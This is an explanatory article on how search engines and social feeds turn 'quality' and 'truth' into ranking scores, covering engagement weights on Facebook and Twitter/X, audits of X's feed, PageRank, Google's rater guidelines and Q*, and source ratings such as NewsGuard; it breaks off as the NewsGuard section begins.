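# Who decides what counts as good content: defining quality and truth for systems that rank information

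## What a ranking system needs in order to rank

A ranking system is software that gives each item a score and shows people the highest-scoring items first. Search engines rank web pages, social media feeds rank posts, and news apps rank articles. An AI assistant that looks something up before answering usually starts from a ranking too. These systems exist because there is far too much to read. According to *Automatically generating and ranking results*, Google's public account of its search engine, the software sorts through hundreds of billions of web pages and other items in a fraction of a second. Most people look at only the first few results, so the order strongly influences what they learn.

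No instrument measures whether content is "good" or "true", so ranking systems rely on stand-ins that a computer can handle, such as counting clicks, looking up a publisher in a table or adding up the votes of a panel. Early designers asked readers what they thought. GroupLens, a mid-1990s system for the discussion forum Usenet, had readers rate posts with a single keystroke and predicted what each reader would like from the ratings of similar readers. But getting people to rate everything they read proved difficult, according to *Beyond Engagement*, a workshop report from Partnership on AI, a non-profit whose members include technology companies, universities and media organisations. Designers turned to clicks and purchases, which people produce anyway.

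### From billions of items to one list

Most large systems work in roughly the same way. *Building Human Values into Recommender Systems* (Stray, Halevy and colleagues, 2022) describes the common design, drawing on co-authors who build such systems at Meta, Google and Spotify. Moderators and their software first remove whatever breaks the platform's rules. A fast, crude filter then cuts the remaining pool, which may hold billions of items, to a few hundred or a few thousand candidates that might suit the user at that moment. A slower, more precise model scores each candidate and selects those with the highest scores. Many systems finally compare the selected items with one another to avoid filling the list with near-duplicates.

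X, formerly Twitter, offers a concrete case. The company put the code of its "For You" feed online in January 2026, as PPC Land's *X's algorithm source code drops* (2026) reported, and updated it in May. In the accompanying description, X (2026) draws candidates from accounts the person follows and from a similarity search across everyone else's posts. Filters drop duplicates, posts past an age limit and anything from a blocked account. A neural network then predicts how likely the person is to take each of fifteen actions, among them liking, replying, sharing, muting the author and reporting the post. The predictions go into one sum:

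Final score = Σ (weightᵢ × P(actionᵢ))

P(actionᵢ) is the predicted probability of an action, and weightᵢ sets how much that action counts. Likes and shares have positive weights, while blocks and reports have negative ones. The description gives the signs of the weights but not their sizes. The software adjusts the scores, for instance by lowering them for authors who already appear in the list, then sorts the posts by score and keeps the top K, where K is the number of places to fill. Twitter's 2023 formula had the same form, as the Knight First Amendment Institute's *Twitter showed us its algorithm. What does it tell us?* explained at the time.

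Ranking systems reduce each item to a single number because, to build a list, the software must determine which of any two items goes higher. The results also have to be consistent, so that if A goes above B and B above C, A goes above C. A single number per item guarantees that. On X, the model scores each post without reference to the other candidates, but the scores for a joke, an obituary and a flood warning still have to be comparable.

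Several measurements at once do not give an order by themselves. Suppose item A is more accurate and item B is fresher. Nothing in the idea of accuracy, or of freshness, fixes how many minutes of freshness one error is worth. If a designer gives accuracy the weight *w*ₐ and freshness the weight *w*ᶠ, then A goes above B exactly when

*w*ₐ × (A's lead in accuracy) > *w*ᶠ × (B's lead in freshness)

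so the ratio of the two weights works as an exchange rate. It is hard to get out of setting one. A designer could sort by accuracy alone and use freshness only to break ties, but that is an exchange rate as well, and an extreme one, under which no amount of freshness makes up for the smallest error. Equal weights are still weights. The cautious course would be to put one item above another only when it is ahead on every measurement, and this leaves most pairs with no order at all.

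The final pass relies a little less on scoring each item separately. Google normally allows no more than two pages from the same site among its top results, according to its guide to its ranking systems. Partnership on AI would go further and have designers score whole feeds, because a naive news ranker might fill all ten top places with stories about one politician, which would be useless as a set even if each story were worthwhile. But software that chooses between two possible feeds still has to compare them, so each feed ends up with a single score.

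### Criterion, proxy, objective, weight, threshold

A *criterion* is the property by which a system is supposed to order items, such as accuracy, usefulness or recency. A *proxy* is a measurable quantity that designers use in place of a criterion they cannot measure directly. In an example from Partnership on AI, the criterion is "timeliness", and a designer can measure it by treating posts from the last day as the most timely and older ones as gradually less so. Someone still has to choose the one-day window, which may suit news but makes little sense for recipes.

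The vaguer the criterion, the wider the gap between it and what the system measures. Early news recommenders took "valuable to the reader" to mean "the reader clicked on the headline", and clickbait grew as a result. Google treats links from prominent websites as one sign that a page is trustworthy, although such links measure reputation. Stray and colleagues think most measurements in these systems are proxies, and point out that a proxy can be off by different amounts for different people. If older people read more slowly, time spent on a page will overstate how much they liked it.

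The *objective* is the quantity that an automated system is built to maximize, usually a formula made of proxies. On X, it is close to the sum above. A *weight* sets how much one proxy counts relative to another in that formula. Google varies the weights by query, so freshness counts for more in a search about current news than in a search for the meaning of a word.

A *threshold* is the score above or below which a system acts. Examples are X's age limit for posts and the confidence level below which Google shows a warning above a set of results. Unlike a weight, a threshold doesn't let a strength in one area make up for a weakness in another, so X excludes a post past the age limit however much the person would have liked it.

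### Four things people mean by "quality"

People use "quality" to mean relevance, workmanship, truth or effect, and many arguments about ranking happen because two people mean different things by it.

Relevance depends on both the item and the request. In an example from Google's guide, a search for "earthquake" might bring up material about preparation on an ordinary day and news just after an earthquake. The preparation page is still accurate, but it is no longer what most people are looking for.

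Workmanship is how well someone has made a thing, given the kind of thing it is. Google's *General Guidelines* (2025), the manual for the human raters who judge samples of Google's results, puts relevance and workmanship on separate scales. "Needs Met" runs from "Fails to Meet" to "Fully Meets" and measures how well a result serves the search. "Page Quality" measures how well a page achieves its own purpose, and the manual says that an encyclopedia page does not automatically rate higher than a humour page. A well-made cat video can therefore have high Page Quality and be no help to someone searching for the symptoms of a heart attack. Page Quality also takes some account of truth and effect, since the manual gives the "Lowest" rating to pages that are harmfully misleading or that harm people.

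Only claims can be true or false, and an item may contain ten of them or none. An opinion column, for example, may contain very little that anyone could check. Production quality doesn't establish accuracy either, since a carefully edited documentary can be false from start to finish and a shaky video with a misspelled caption can be accurate.

That leaves the effect on the reader, meaning what the person believes or does afterwards. The clearest evidence comes from research on COVID-19 vaccines. Scheffler (2024), in *Jenny Allen Vaccine Misinformation*, compares two Facebook posts. One is a false post about tracking microchips in the vaccine, which carries a misinformation flag, and the other is a factual article about a healthy young person who died after the injection, which carries none. Even if every sentence in the article is true, a reader can come away greatly overestimating the danger.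 Jennifer Allen, the study's lead author, found that false posts were more persuasive per viewing. But Penn Engineering's *Reexamining Misinformation* reports that the accurate but sceptical stories had the larger total effect, because far more people saw them. The persuasion figures come from survey answers, so the total is an estimate and not a count of people who went unvaccinated.

The finding complicates ranking by effect, because an item's total effect depends on how many people see it, which the ranking partly determines. An item can also affect people other than its reader. Google's *General Guidelines* (2024) use the heading "Your Money or Your Life" for topics that could seriously harm people's health, finances or safety, or society. They count harm to the reader, to people the reader affects, and to groups or society at large.

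### Four posts after a flood

Suppose a river floods a town, and four posts could go at the top of a resident's feed. A bystander with a new account posted a video six minutes ago, with a caption saying the bridge has collapsed, and nobody has verified it. A columnist published an angry piece blaming the council 24 minutes ago. A news agency filed a report an hour ago. Three hours ago, the water authority issued a dull notice telling everyone east of the river to boil their tap water.

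The figures below are invented, and each runs from 0 to 1. Recency falls steadily from 1 for a new post to 0 at four hours. The click score is an item's predicted chance of a click divided by the highest chance among the four items. Those chances are 15 per cent for the column, 12 for the video, 6 for the report and 1.5 for the notice. The source rating comes from a table of publishers. Checked accuracy is the share of an item's factual claims that a checker has confirmed. No one has checked the video yet, so the engineers have entered 0.5.

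| Post | Recency | Predicted clicks | Source rating | Checked accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Eyewitness video | 0.975 (1st) | 0.80 (2nd) | 0.10 (4th) | 0.50 (3rd) |
| Angry opinion | 0.90 (2nd) | 1.00 (1st) | 0.50 (3rd) | 0.25 (4th) |
| News agency report | 0.75 (3rd) | 0.40 (3rd) | 0.95 (1st) | 0.90 (2nd) |
| Official notice | 0.25 (4th) | 0.10 (4th) | 0.80 (2nd) | 1.00 (1st) |

Each of the four posts ranks first under one of the four proxies. When the proxies are combined, the ranking depends on their weights. With equal weights of 0.25, the agency report scores 0.75, the column 0.66, the video 0.59, and the notice, the only item without an error, comes last with 0.54. If clicks get a weight of 0.7 and the other proxies 0.1 each, the column ranks first and the notice is again last. If accuracy gets the 0.7 instead, the notice rises to second, just behind the agency report. It ranks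 first only if accuracy gets more than 0.76 of the total weight and the other three proxies split the rest evenly, and few designers would give accuracy that much weight in a feed that people open for entertainment.

The engineers assigned the unchecked video its 0.5 without measuring anything. If they had entered 0, the video would have ranked below the column for accuracy, and if they had hidden unchecked items, it wouldn't have appeared at all. If the bridge really is gone, that video may be the only warning anyone gets in the first half hour.

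None of the columns measures relevance or effect. Someone who searches "is the tap water safe" wants the notice, while a cousin abroad probably wants the agency report. The notice is the post most likely to keep a resident from falling ill, but the fewest people will click it. Google's SOS Alerts partly address this by showing updates from local, national or international authorities during floods and other disasters. A notice shown this way doesn't have to attract clicks, but somebody still has to decide which events count as disasters and which bodies count as authorities.

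### What to ask of any method

For any scoring criterion a designer proposes, we need to know which property it refers to, who or what measures that property, and how the system uses the score.

The names companies use do not reliably indicate which property a system ranks by. Google uses "relevance" for the match between a page and a query. X calls the output of its formula a "relevance score", but that score is a forecast of behaviour, and users of the feed make no request that a post could match.

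Stray and colleagues distinguish measurements based on recorded behaviour, surveys and human annotation. Behavioural data is plentiful but only roughly reflects what people value. Platforms can use surveys to ask almost anything (Facebook has asked people whether a post was "worth their time"), but surveys reach only a tiny fraction of users. Annotation requires money or staff time. At Sweden's public broadcaster, for example, editors rate each story for importance, public service value and lifespan.

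Systems differ just as much in how they use the number. Google uses its raters' judgements to test its search engine and as examples for improving it, and no single judgement moves a page up or down. A large number of valid copyright removals against a site, however, can lead Google to demote the site's other pages, showing them lower without removing them. How much a mistake matters therefore depends on how the system uses the number. If the bystander in the flood is in fact a reliable hydrologist whom the publisher table has wrongly given 0.10, the error lowers the video's score by at most 0.09 in a sum where source rating has a weight of 0.1, but a rule that hides every source rated below 0.3 would hide the video completely.

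## Using what people click and watch as the measure of quality

Most large feeds rank items by *engagement*, meaning recorded behaviour such as clicks, likes, replies, shares and viewing time. *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media* (Milli, Carroll and colleagues, 2023) describes how Twitter's software in April 2023 predicted ten kinds of engagement with each tweet, including whether the user would linger on it for at least two minutes. According to press reports from late 2021, TikTok's software predicted how long someone would watch a video and whether they would like it or comment. Designers who rank this way rely on *revealed preference*, inferring what people want from what they do. The alternative is to rely on *stated preference* by asking people what they want.

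### One weight can reverse the order

The usual formula is the weighted sum that X uses. With only three actions it might look like this:

Score = 0.5 × P(like) + 1 × P(repost) + *w* × P(reply)

Suppose the software has to rank two posts for one user. One explains how to fix a dripping tap, and the other claims that tenants never look after their homes. The probabilities below are invented.

| Post | P(like) | P(repost) | P(reply) | Score if *w* = 27 | Score if *w* = 13.5 |
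|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dripping tap | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.005 | 0.225 | 0.158 |
| Tenants | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.009 | 0.263 | 0.142 |

The post about tenants ranks first with a reply weight of 27, but the post about the tap ranks first with a weight of 13.5, even though the posts and the user are the same. The tenants post scores 0.07 lower on likes and reposts combined, but its reply probability is 0.004 higher, so it ranks first whenever the reply weight *w* is above 0.07 ÷ 0.004, or 17.5. A large weight also magnifies mistakes. If the model overestimates the chance of a reply by one percentage point, a weight of 27 adds 0.27 to the score, which is more than either post's total score.

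Both of these reply weights are real. Twitter published the higher one in spring 2023 and replaced it with the lower one soon afterwards.

### Facebook's points and Twitter's weights

In 2018 Facebook made a points system for user interactions central to its News Feed, announcing that it would favour "meaningful social interactions", meaning posts that get friends and relatives talking. In 2021 the *Wall Street Journal* published the point values from leaked internal documents. A like earned 1 point, an emoji reaction or a reshare without text earned 5, and a substantial comment or reshare earned 30, with multipliers that depended on how the person interacting was connected to the person who posted.

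The *Washington Post*, also working from leaked documents, reported that an angry-face reaction, like the other emoji reactions, had counted as five likes since 2017. Facebook cut the angry face's weight to four likes in 2018, to one and a half in April 2020 and to zero that September. The company's data scientists had found in 2019 that posts with many angry reactions were disproportionately likely to contain misinformation, toxicity or low-quality news. After the last cut, according to the *Post*, people saw less misinformation and less disturbing material, and their activity on Facebook did not fall. A weight of zero is a fairly mild remedy, though, because an infuriating post can still rank higher because of its comments.

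Twitter put much of its ranking code online at the end of March 2023, but published accounts still disagree about how much a reply counted. In the week after the release, NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics shared a formula that Jeff Allen, a former Facebook data scientist, had found in one of the explanatory files. A like counted for half a retweet, a reply for 27 retweets, and a reply that the tweet's author responded to for 75. The Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter then updated the file. Landian News' *Twitter Updates Recommendation Algorithm Weights Under Elon Musk's Leadership* lists the new values as 0.5 for a like, 1 for a retweet, 13.5 for a reply and 12 for a click through to a profile.

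The correct figure is 27 for the first version and 13.5 for the version of April 2023. The two are easy to confuse because 13.5 is 27 times the weight of a like, so *How Twitter's Algorithm Really Works* gives both numbers side by side. A third set of figures also circulated, with 30 for a like, 20 for a retweet and only 1 for a reply. *Twitter’s Recommendation Algorithm* repeats them, but according to the NYU centre they come from Twitter's search code and have nothing to do with the feed.

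The April version also had large negative weights. PostEverywhere, a software vendor, quotes −74 for negative feedback, such as blocking or muting the author, and −369 for reporting the tweet. A one-in-a-thousand chance of a report would take 0.369 off the score, enough to give both posts in the example a negative score.

### What X published in 2026

The system that X released in January 2026 makes its predictions with a single large model called Phoenix. xAI's *Phoenix* (2026), the technical description from X's affiliated AI company, calls it a transformer, the type of neural network behind chatbots, and its code comes from Grok-1, an xAI language model. Phoenix takes in coded representations of the user, the posts and authors in the user's history, and what the user did with each post. It predicts the user's next action rather than the next piece of text, as a chatbot's model would, so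 the shared architecture doesn't make it a judge of writing.

In May, X added components for what it calls content understanding. A version of Grok that handles text and images processes posts as they arrive, to convert them into numbers for the rest of the system and to enforce the platform's rules. But the final score remained a weighted sum of predicted engagement, with no term for accuracy or quality.

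Neither release gave the sizes of the weights. Knowing only whether each weight was positive or negative, an outsider could tell that a reply helped a post but not whether it helped more than a like. In Engadget's *X's 'open source' algorithm isn't a win for transparency, researchers say*, John Thickstun, a computer scientist at Cornell, called the published code "redacted" and said that nobody could use it for a real audit.

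X added the sizes on 13 August, according to Antipov's (2026) Russian report *Копирование ссылки ценнее лайка в 40 раз* ("Copying a link is worth 40 times a like"). Slashdot quotes Keith Coleman, a product executive at X, telling TechCrunch that outsiders could now run some of the systems themselves, including the ranker. The most detailed reading of the new code is JOPR's *A Like Is Worth 0.5*, by a blogger who used AI to help read the code. The article lists about sixty predictions per post, each with its own weight. The table compares some of these weights with the Twitter values.

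| Action | Twitter, March 2023 | Twitter, April 2023 | X, August 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Like | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Reply | 27 | 13.5 | 5 (20 for some friends' posts) |
| Copying the link | – | – | 20 |
| Report | – | −369 | −234 |

A dash means only that the accounts above give no figure. The reply weight has fallen a lot, but the columns are not strictly comparable because the other terms and the model that makes the predictions have also changed.

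Many readers took the weights to mean that one report cancels 468 likes, since 234 divided by 0.5 is 468. JOPR explains that this is a mistake because the weights multiply the predicted probability that a particular viewer will act, not the number of likes or reports a post already has. Reports are so rare that the predicted chance of one is tiny, and only a large weight lets it affect the result. A comment in the code gives the same reason for the uneven sizes of the weights in general. We therefore can't tell much about which action matters more in practice by comparing two weights unless we also know how often people take each action.

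The software then adjusts the score. It multiplies the score by 0.75 for posts from accounts the user doesn't follow, and for replies and reposts from accounts the user does follow. It also reduces the scores of an author's later posts in the same feed, to 62.5 per cent for the second, 43.75 for the third and about 34 for the fourth, with a floor of 25. Those figures fit the formula 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.5ᵏ, where *k* is the number of posts by that author already counted. The software can also move one post with fewer than 1,000 views, by an author with fewer than 1,000 followers, up to around fifteenth place. These rules come from X's staff, not from what the user did. The staff decided that a feed full of one person would be bad, even if the user eagerly clicked on that person's posts.

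Even a complete list of weights leaves out much of what determines a feed. The Knight First Amendment Institute points out that two models with different algorithms but the same training data will usually behave more alike than two with the same algorithm but different data, because models learn their behaviour from the data. Leibniz-HBI's *Code of X’s Algorithm Published* (2026), a comment from a German media research institute, applies this to anger. If furious posts attract replies and shares, a model trained on replies and shares will favour furious posts even if nobody instructs it to. The mechanism is plausible, but researchers can't tell how strong the effect is from the code, so they have to look at what people actually see.

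### The case for letting behaviour decide

There is a good argument for using engagement. An editor chooses one front page for everybody and can be snobbish, partisan or wrong about what readers care about. A system that learns from behaviour can show an amateur beekeeper posts about bees without anyone deciding whether bees are important. Behavioural data is also far more plentiful than survey answers, and it may be more accurate, since people tend to give respectable answers when asked. In Twitter's own randomized experiments, which Milli and colleagues cite, people spent more time on the platform with the engagement-based timeline than with a chronological one.

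Critics sometimes blame ranking for things people sought out. Studies of YouTube found that viewers often reached extreme channels through subscriptions and links from other websites, which suggests that at least part of the demand was there already. Before these studies, many writers had held for years that YouTube's recommendations led viewers to such channels step by step.

Jon Kleinberg, Sendhil Mullainathan and Manish Raghavan challenge the assumption that people's behaviour reveals their preferences. In their paper on inconsistent preferences and engagement optimization, they model a person as having an impulsive side and a reflective side, either of which can keep the person scrolling. Two people might each spend forty minutes on a feed, and the platform would record the same time for both. But one might have been reading about a trip she is planning and would happily do it again,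 while the other opened the app to check one message and regrets the remaining thirty-nine minutes.

Even a platform that sincerely wanted to make its users happy would make the same error if it could observe only their behaviour, and more testing wouldn't correct it. If a new design adds ten minutes to the average visit, the experiment looks like a success whether the minutes were enjoyable or compulsive. To tell the two apart, the platform needs other evidence, such as survey answers or whether people come back in the long run.

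The reflective side may sometimes be wrong. Someone may say in a survey that they want long investigations and then be content with football results, and it would be odd to insist that the survey answer was their real wish. The two sides disagree about which evidence to trust when what people do differs from what they say. Researchers can measure how often this happens.

### The 2023 audit of Twitter

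Milli and colleagues tried to separate what people deliberately choose from what the ranking adds. Between 11 and 27 February 2023, they recruited 806 US Twitter users through an online platform for paid survey work. Participants used Twitter at least a few times a week and followed at least fifty accounts. A browser extension collected the first ten tweets the engagement-based timeline would have shown each person, hiding the page while it worked so that nobody saw the tweets early. At the same time, the researchers fetched the ten most recent tweets from accounts the person followed.

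The participants then rated all the tweets in random order, without being told which timeline each came from. They judged how angry, sad, anxious or happy each tweet's author seemed and how the tweet made them feel. If a tweet was political, they also judged its leaning, whether its author was hostile to the other side, and how it affected their view of each side. Finally, for every tweet, they said whether they wanted to see tweets like it on Twitter, which the researchers used as the measure of stated preference. The researchers had registered their hypotheses and analysis in advance.

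The table gives differences between the two timelines in standard deviations, a unit based on how widely the ratings varied in the chronological timeline.

| Outcome | Engagement-based timeline compared with chronological |
|---|---|
| Anger expressed by the author | +0.47 |
| Anxiety expressed by the author | +0.23 |
| Sadness expressed by the author | +0.22 |
| Partisanship of political tweets | +0.24 |
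| Hostility to the other political side | +0.24 |
| Reader's view of the other side | −0.17 |
| Reader's view of their own side | +0.08 |

The effect on anger is large for a study of this kind. If the ratings followed a bell curve, the average tweet in the engagement-based timeline would have been angrier than about 68 per cent of the chronological ones. For hostility the figure would be about 59 per cent, a clear but modest difference. The changes in how readers felt about each side were smaller still, and the researchers measured them right after each tweet, so the study doesn't show whether they lasted.

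One of the five main predictions failed. Milli and colleagues had expected the engagement-based timeline to make people happier and less angry, sad or anxious, reasoning that a company tests its feed for whether people come back. But readers reported more of all four emotions, including happiness, which makes the feed harder to describe simply as unpleasant.

Participants' ratings could have reflected their own politics, so the researchers also had GPT-4, a language model, judge the tweets' leaning, emotion and hostility. The results were in the same direction. The strongest evidence against the argument from free choice is that participants, when asked, did not prefer the political tweets the algorithm had picked for them. A comparison with the chronological timeline alone couldn't have ruled out that people followed calm accounts but secretly wanted the angriest tweets from them, but participants'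 answers about each tweet didn't support that explanation.

The team then built a third timeline for each person from the collected tweets that the person said they valued most. It contained less anger, partisanship and hostility to the other side than the engagement-based timeline. But it may also have reinforced people's existing views, because its tweets tended to agree with them. Ranking tweets by what people say they value can thus reduce both hostility and contact with the other side. The ratings can't be used to determine whether that is an improvement, because that depends on what political content in a feed is for.

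This third timeline was exploratory. It could only rearrange about twenty tweets per person from the other two timelines, and nobody used it as their feed for a week. An actual feed built on survey answers would have to predict those answers for millions of posts that no one had rated, and authors would soon learn what kind of post got good answers.

The audit describes Twitter in February 2023, before the company published its weights and long before Phoenix. The chronological timeline is not a neutral standard, since it favors accounts that post constantly and leaves out everyone the user doesn't follow. Some of the measured difference may come from the wider pool of authors in the engagement-based timeline rather than from how it ranked them.

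### Later studies of X

Germain Gauthier of Bocconi University and colleagues ran a much larger experiment from July to September 2023, published in *Nature* in February 2026. The team randomly assigned 4,965 American users to the algorithmic or the chronological feed for seven weeks. People who moved from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one shifted towards conservative positions on several current issues, La Nación's *Algoritmo de X (antes Twitter) promueve contenido conservador* reports. They became 4.7 percentage points more likely to prioritize issues that Republicans emphasize, such as crime and immigration, and 7.4 points less likely to view Ukraine's president favourably, according to Rzeczpospolita's *AI zmienia poglądy polityczne użytkowników?*. Neither party identification nor hostility between the parties changed measurably.

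The algorithm raised the share of right-wing content by 2.9 percentage points and showed fewer posts from traditional news media. It also led people to follow conservative activists. Switching people from the algorithmic to the chronological feed had no comparable effect on their opinions. The researchers think this is because people keep following the accounts they found through the algorithm.

Ranking influenced some of the decisions users made about whom to follow, so even a chronological feed doesn't reflect only their free choices. If this also happened to the 806 participants in the Milli audit, earlier ranking had already partly shaped their chronological timelines, and the comparison may have understated ranking's effect.

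*Value misalignment in X's feed algorithm* (Epstein, Jahanbakhsh and colleagues, *Proceedings of the National Academy of Sciences*, August 2026) compares the values expressed in the posts X users see with the values those users say they hold. The researchers recruited 715 American users in September and October 2024, with quotas for ethnicity, gender and party. Each participant filled in a standard psychological questionnaire covering nineteen values, such as tolerance, dominance and hedonism. A browser extension then collected posts from their "For You" feed and their feed of followed accounts.

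Gault (2026) reports in *X's Algorithm Feeds Off Ragebait and Impacts Democrats More, Study Finds* that posts from accounts people followed matched their stated values, while posts the algorithm was more likely to amplify tended to conflict with them. The pattern held for supporters of both parties but was stronger for Democrats. Epstein told Gault that he didn't know why. X may carry more right-wing content, or Democrats may argue more with posts they dislike. In an article for general readers carried by Stuff, the researchers add that the feed was most likely to amplify posts about upholding tradition, following rules or keeping society safe.

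The most useful result, as Gault reports it, is that the mismatch with people's values showed up when they replied. Stanford HAI's *Your ‘For You’ Algorithm Disagrees With You* (2026), the university's own summary, says more broadly that users engage more with content they disagree with than with content they like. Gault's narrower account fits the paper's argument better. Replies made up only 6.8 per cent of interactions, but the researchers found some evidence that the algorithm learned more from them than from more common actions.

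The published weights show how that could happen. If 6.8 of every 100 interactions are replies and, for simplicity, the rest are likes, then at the August 2026 weights the replies contribute 6.8 × 5 = 34 to the score and the likes 93.2 × 0.5 = 46.6. Replies would then be under 7 per cent of the interactions but about 42 per cent of the score. With Twitter's April 2023 reply weight, their share of the score would be about 66 per cent. X has not published the weights it used in 2024, and the study was observational, so this calculation illustrates the mechanism but does not explain the result.

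Nikita Bier, X's former head of product, answered that the finding "is no longer true". In a post quoted in Engadget's *Study finds X algorithm prioritizes ragebait that disproportionately impacts Democrats*, he conceded that predicted replies had been the largest cause of people seeing infuriating posts. He wrote that in July the company had given the reply predictor a "15x boost" for posts by friends, which had greatly reduced the problem. The code that JOPR examined appears to contain the same change, but it adds 15 to the usual reply weight of 5 for original posts between people who follow each other, which makes the weight four times as large rather than fifteen. The change is reasonable, since replies to friends are more likely to be friendly conversation, and it gives friends' posts a better chance of outranking provocative posts by strangers. But strangers' provocative posts still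 get the usual reply weight of 5, and no outside researcher has yet tested Bier's claim about the results.

### Writing for the score

Authors respond to whatever the score rewards, and under the August weights they do best by irritating readers enough to get a reply but not enough to be reported. Suppose an author ends a post with a deliberately annoying question and the predicted chance of a reply rises from 1 to 3 per cent. The score rises by 0.02 × 5 = 0.1. To gain as much from likes, the author would have to raise the chance of a like by 20 percentage points, which probably means writing a much better post. But if the question also raises the chance of a report by more than about one in 2,300, the penalty outweighs the gain from replies.

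People who advise authors have reached much the same conclusion. On the day of the January release, PiunikaWeb (2026) told readers to leave hooks that invite replies and to be "slightly contrarian without crossing into spam territory". After the August release, Houghton (2026), in *X Opens Algorithm*, explained to musicians how native video, "reply loops" and penalties for links affect promotion on X. Malk, in *Elon just dropped the ENTIRE X algorithm*, told people to stop trying for likes, saying that sharing a link "is worth 40x a like". Authors can act on this claim as readily as on an accurate one, even though it mistakes a weight on a predicted probability for the value of each action.

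The evidence that ranking affects what people write is better for Facebook after 2018 than for X, where this advice doesn't prove that posts have changed. According to the internal documents in the *Wall Street Journal*, political parties in Europe told Facebook that its new formula had pushed them towards attacking their opponents. One Polish party's social media team said its posts had gone from an even split between positive and negative to 80 per cent negative because of the change in the algorithm. This was the party's own account, and politicians have obvious motives for blaming Facebook. But the parties were admitting to something unflattering, and the points would encourage the shift they described.

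Once authors write for the score, the proxy loses some of its value as evidence, a pattern known as Goodhart's law. A reply used to be a sign that a post had started a conversation, but when authors plant questions to collect replies, it may show only that they know the formula. The model then trains on the behaviour those posts produce. If people answer the planted questions, their replies look like a strong preference for such questions, and the next feed contains more of them.

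## Rating the source instead of the item

A *source rating* is a score for a publisher or website that a ranking system applies to everything it publishes, like the scores in the publisher table of the flood example. One reason to score the publisher instead of the item is that an author trying to raise a score can reword a post in a minute, while a publisher needs much longer to change its whole record.

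Rating sources also takes less work than rating articles. A newspaper that runs 150 articles a day produces about 55,000 a year, and one rating covers them all. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023) note in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets* that fact-checkers can evaluate only a small fraction of what people post each day. According to research quoted by Nieman Lab, judging articles directly would also delay scores for new ones. A publisher's score already exists when an article appears, so in the first hour after a bridge collapses, it may be the only evidence about accuracy that a ranking system has.

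Rating the source assumes that a publisher's past work helps predict the quality of its next article. Designers have tried to measure that work through links, paid raters, professional journalists and surveys of the public.

### Counting links

Google's founders, Larry Page and Sergey Brin, described PageRank in 1998. It counts a link to a page as a recommendation, and a recommendation is worth more if it comes from a page that is itself well recommended. The score of a page *p* is

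PR(*p*) = (1 − *d*)/*N* + *d* × Σ PR(*q*)/L(*q*)

where *N* is the number of pages, the sum runs over every page *q* that links to *p*, and L(*q*) is the number of links on *q*. The constant *d* is usually 0.85. We can read the result as the share of time a bored reader would spend on each page, if that reader followed a random link 85 per cent of the time and otherwise jumped to a page at random.

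Take four pages from the flooded town. The last column shows what happens if the shop pays the blog for a link.

| Page | Links to | PageRank | After the shop buys a link |
|---|---|---|---|
| News agency | Authority, blog | 0.414 | 0.376 |
| Water authority | Agency | 0.336 | 0.333 |
| Town blog | Agency, authority | 0.213 | 0.197 |
| Water-filter shop | Authority | 0.038 | 0.093 |

Each score depends on the others, so the software starts every page at 0.25 and applies the formula repeatedly until the scores settle. After one round the authority leads the agency by 0.46 to 0.36, because three pages link to it and only two link to the agency. In the next round the agency overtakes the authority, because the authority's only outgoing link passes its whole contribution to the agency, while the agency splits its own between two pages.

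Nobody links to the shop at first, so it gets only the minimum score, 0.15 ÷ 4. One paid link multiplies that score by about two and a half, even though the shop's page hasn't changed. Google forbids links bought to influence rankings, but it has to detect them to enforce the rule. In 2011 the *New York Times* reported that thousands of links on unrelated websites had helped the retailer J.C. Penney reach the top of Google's results for searches such as "dresses". The company denied authorizing the links, and Google demoted its pages.

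PageRank scores pages, though people often use versions of it to score whole websites. Google stopped publishing the scores in 2016, so Lin and colleagues used an open-source imitation to measure how prominent various news sites were. They treated it as a measure of importance and took their measures of quality from other sources, which seems right, since people also link to things because they are famous, useful or outrageous.

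### Google's raters and its page-quality score

Google has more than 10,000 human raters worldwide, according to *Introducing the Google Page Quality Rating Scorecard* (Shepard, 2024). The January 2025 edition of Google's manual for them has more than 180 pages. Search Engine Land's *Google updates search quality raters guidelines adding AI Overview examples* (2025) reports that an update later that year added new definitions and examples but did not change the rating guidance.

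The Page Quality rating covers a page's purpose, its possible harm, and the effort, originality and skill behind its main content. Raters also look into the reputation of the website and the author. Under the manual, they look for evidence from independent sources, such as reviews and news coverage, because a site's account of itself is weak evidence. So a rating of one page is partly a rating of its source. If a small organization has no reputation, good or bad, raters are not supposed to count that against it.

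Google's *An overview of our rater guidelines for Search* describes the side-by-side tests that produce many of the ratings. A rater sees the current search engine's results next to those of a proposed version and judges how well the pages in each set answer the query.

No single rating moves a page, but the US antitrust case against Google revealed how the ratings help to shape the ranking. In February 2025 Hyung-Jin Kim, a Google engineer, explained the ranking system to the company's expert witness, and notes of the conversation became a trial exhibit. According to the U.S. Department of Justice's *February 18, 2025 Call with Google Engineer HJ Kim* (2025), Google's engineers build most ranking signals by fitting curves to data that include page content, clicks and raters' labels. A typical curve is the S-shaped sigmoid:

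Signal = 1 / (1 + e^(−*k*(*x* − *m*)))

Here *x* is the raw measurement, *k* sets the steepness and *m* is the midpoint, which engineers sometimes choose by hand. Suppose *x* is the number of independent websites that mention a publisher, and *k* is 0.1. With a midpoint of 50, a publisher with 30 mentions scores 0.12. If an engineer moves the midpoint to 30, the same publisher scores 0.50. (The example is invented, since the public version of the notes has many passages blacked out and contains no actual curves.)

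The notes describe a page-quality score called Q*, which represents trustworthiness and is "largely related to the site rather than the query". Kim said he had started the page-quality team 17 years earlier, when content farms were paying students 50 cents an article and producing thousands of articles on each topic. These pages could match a query very well, so matching alone could not screen them out. Q* can sometimes vary with the query. For example, when someone wants narrow technical information, Google may favour a more technical site over a good general one.

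PageRank is one input to the quality score. The U.S. District Court for the District of Columbia (2025) gave the traditional description, in which PageRank depends on how many links a page receives and how important they are. Kim described it as "distance from a known good source", which suggests that Google now measures from a set of trusted starting points. In that case a bought link from an obscure blog would do little to raise a page's score, but somebody has to choose the starting points. The court declined to make Google share its quality measures with competitors, partly because Google builds them largely from sources other than user data. Outsiders therefore know roughly what goes into Q* but can't calculate it for any site.

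### NewsGuard's nine criteria

NewsGuard, founded in 2018 by the journalist Steven Brill and the former *Wall Street Journal* publisher Gordon Crovitz, publishes the formula it uses to rate news sources. Its analysts are journalists, and it sells their ratings to readers, advertising firms and AI companies. In *News Reliability Ratings*, the company claims to cover more than 35,000 sources, whose publishers account for over 95 per cent of online engagement with news.

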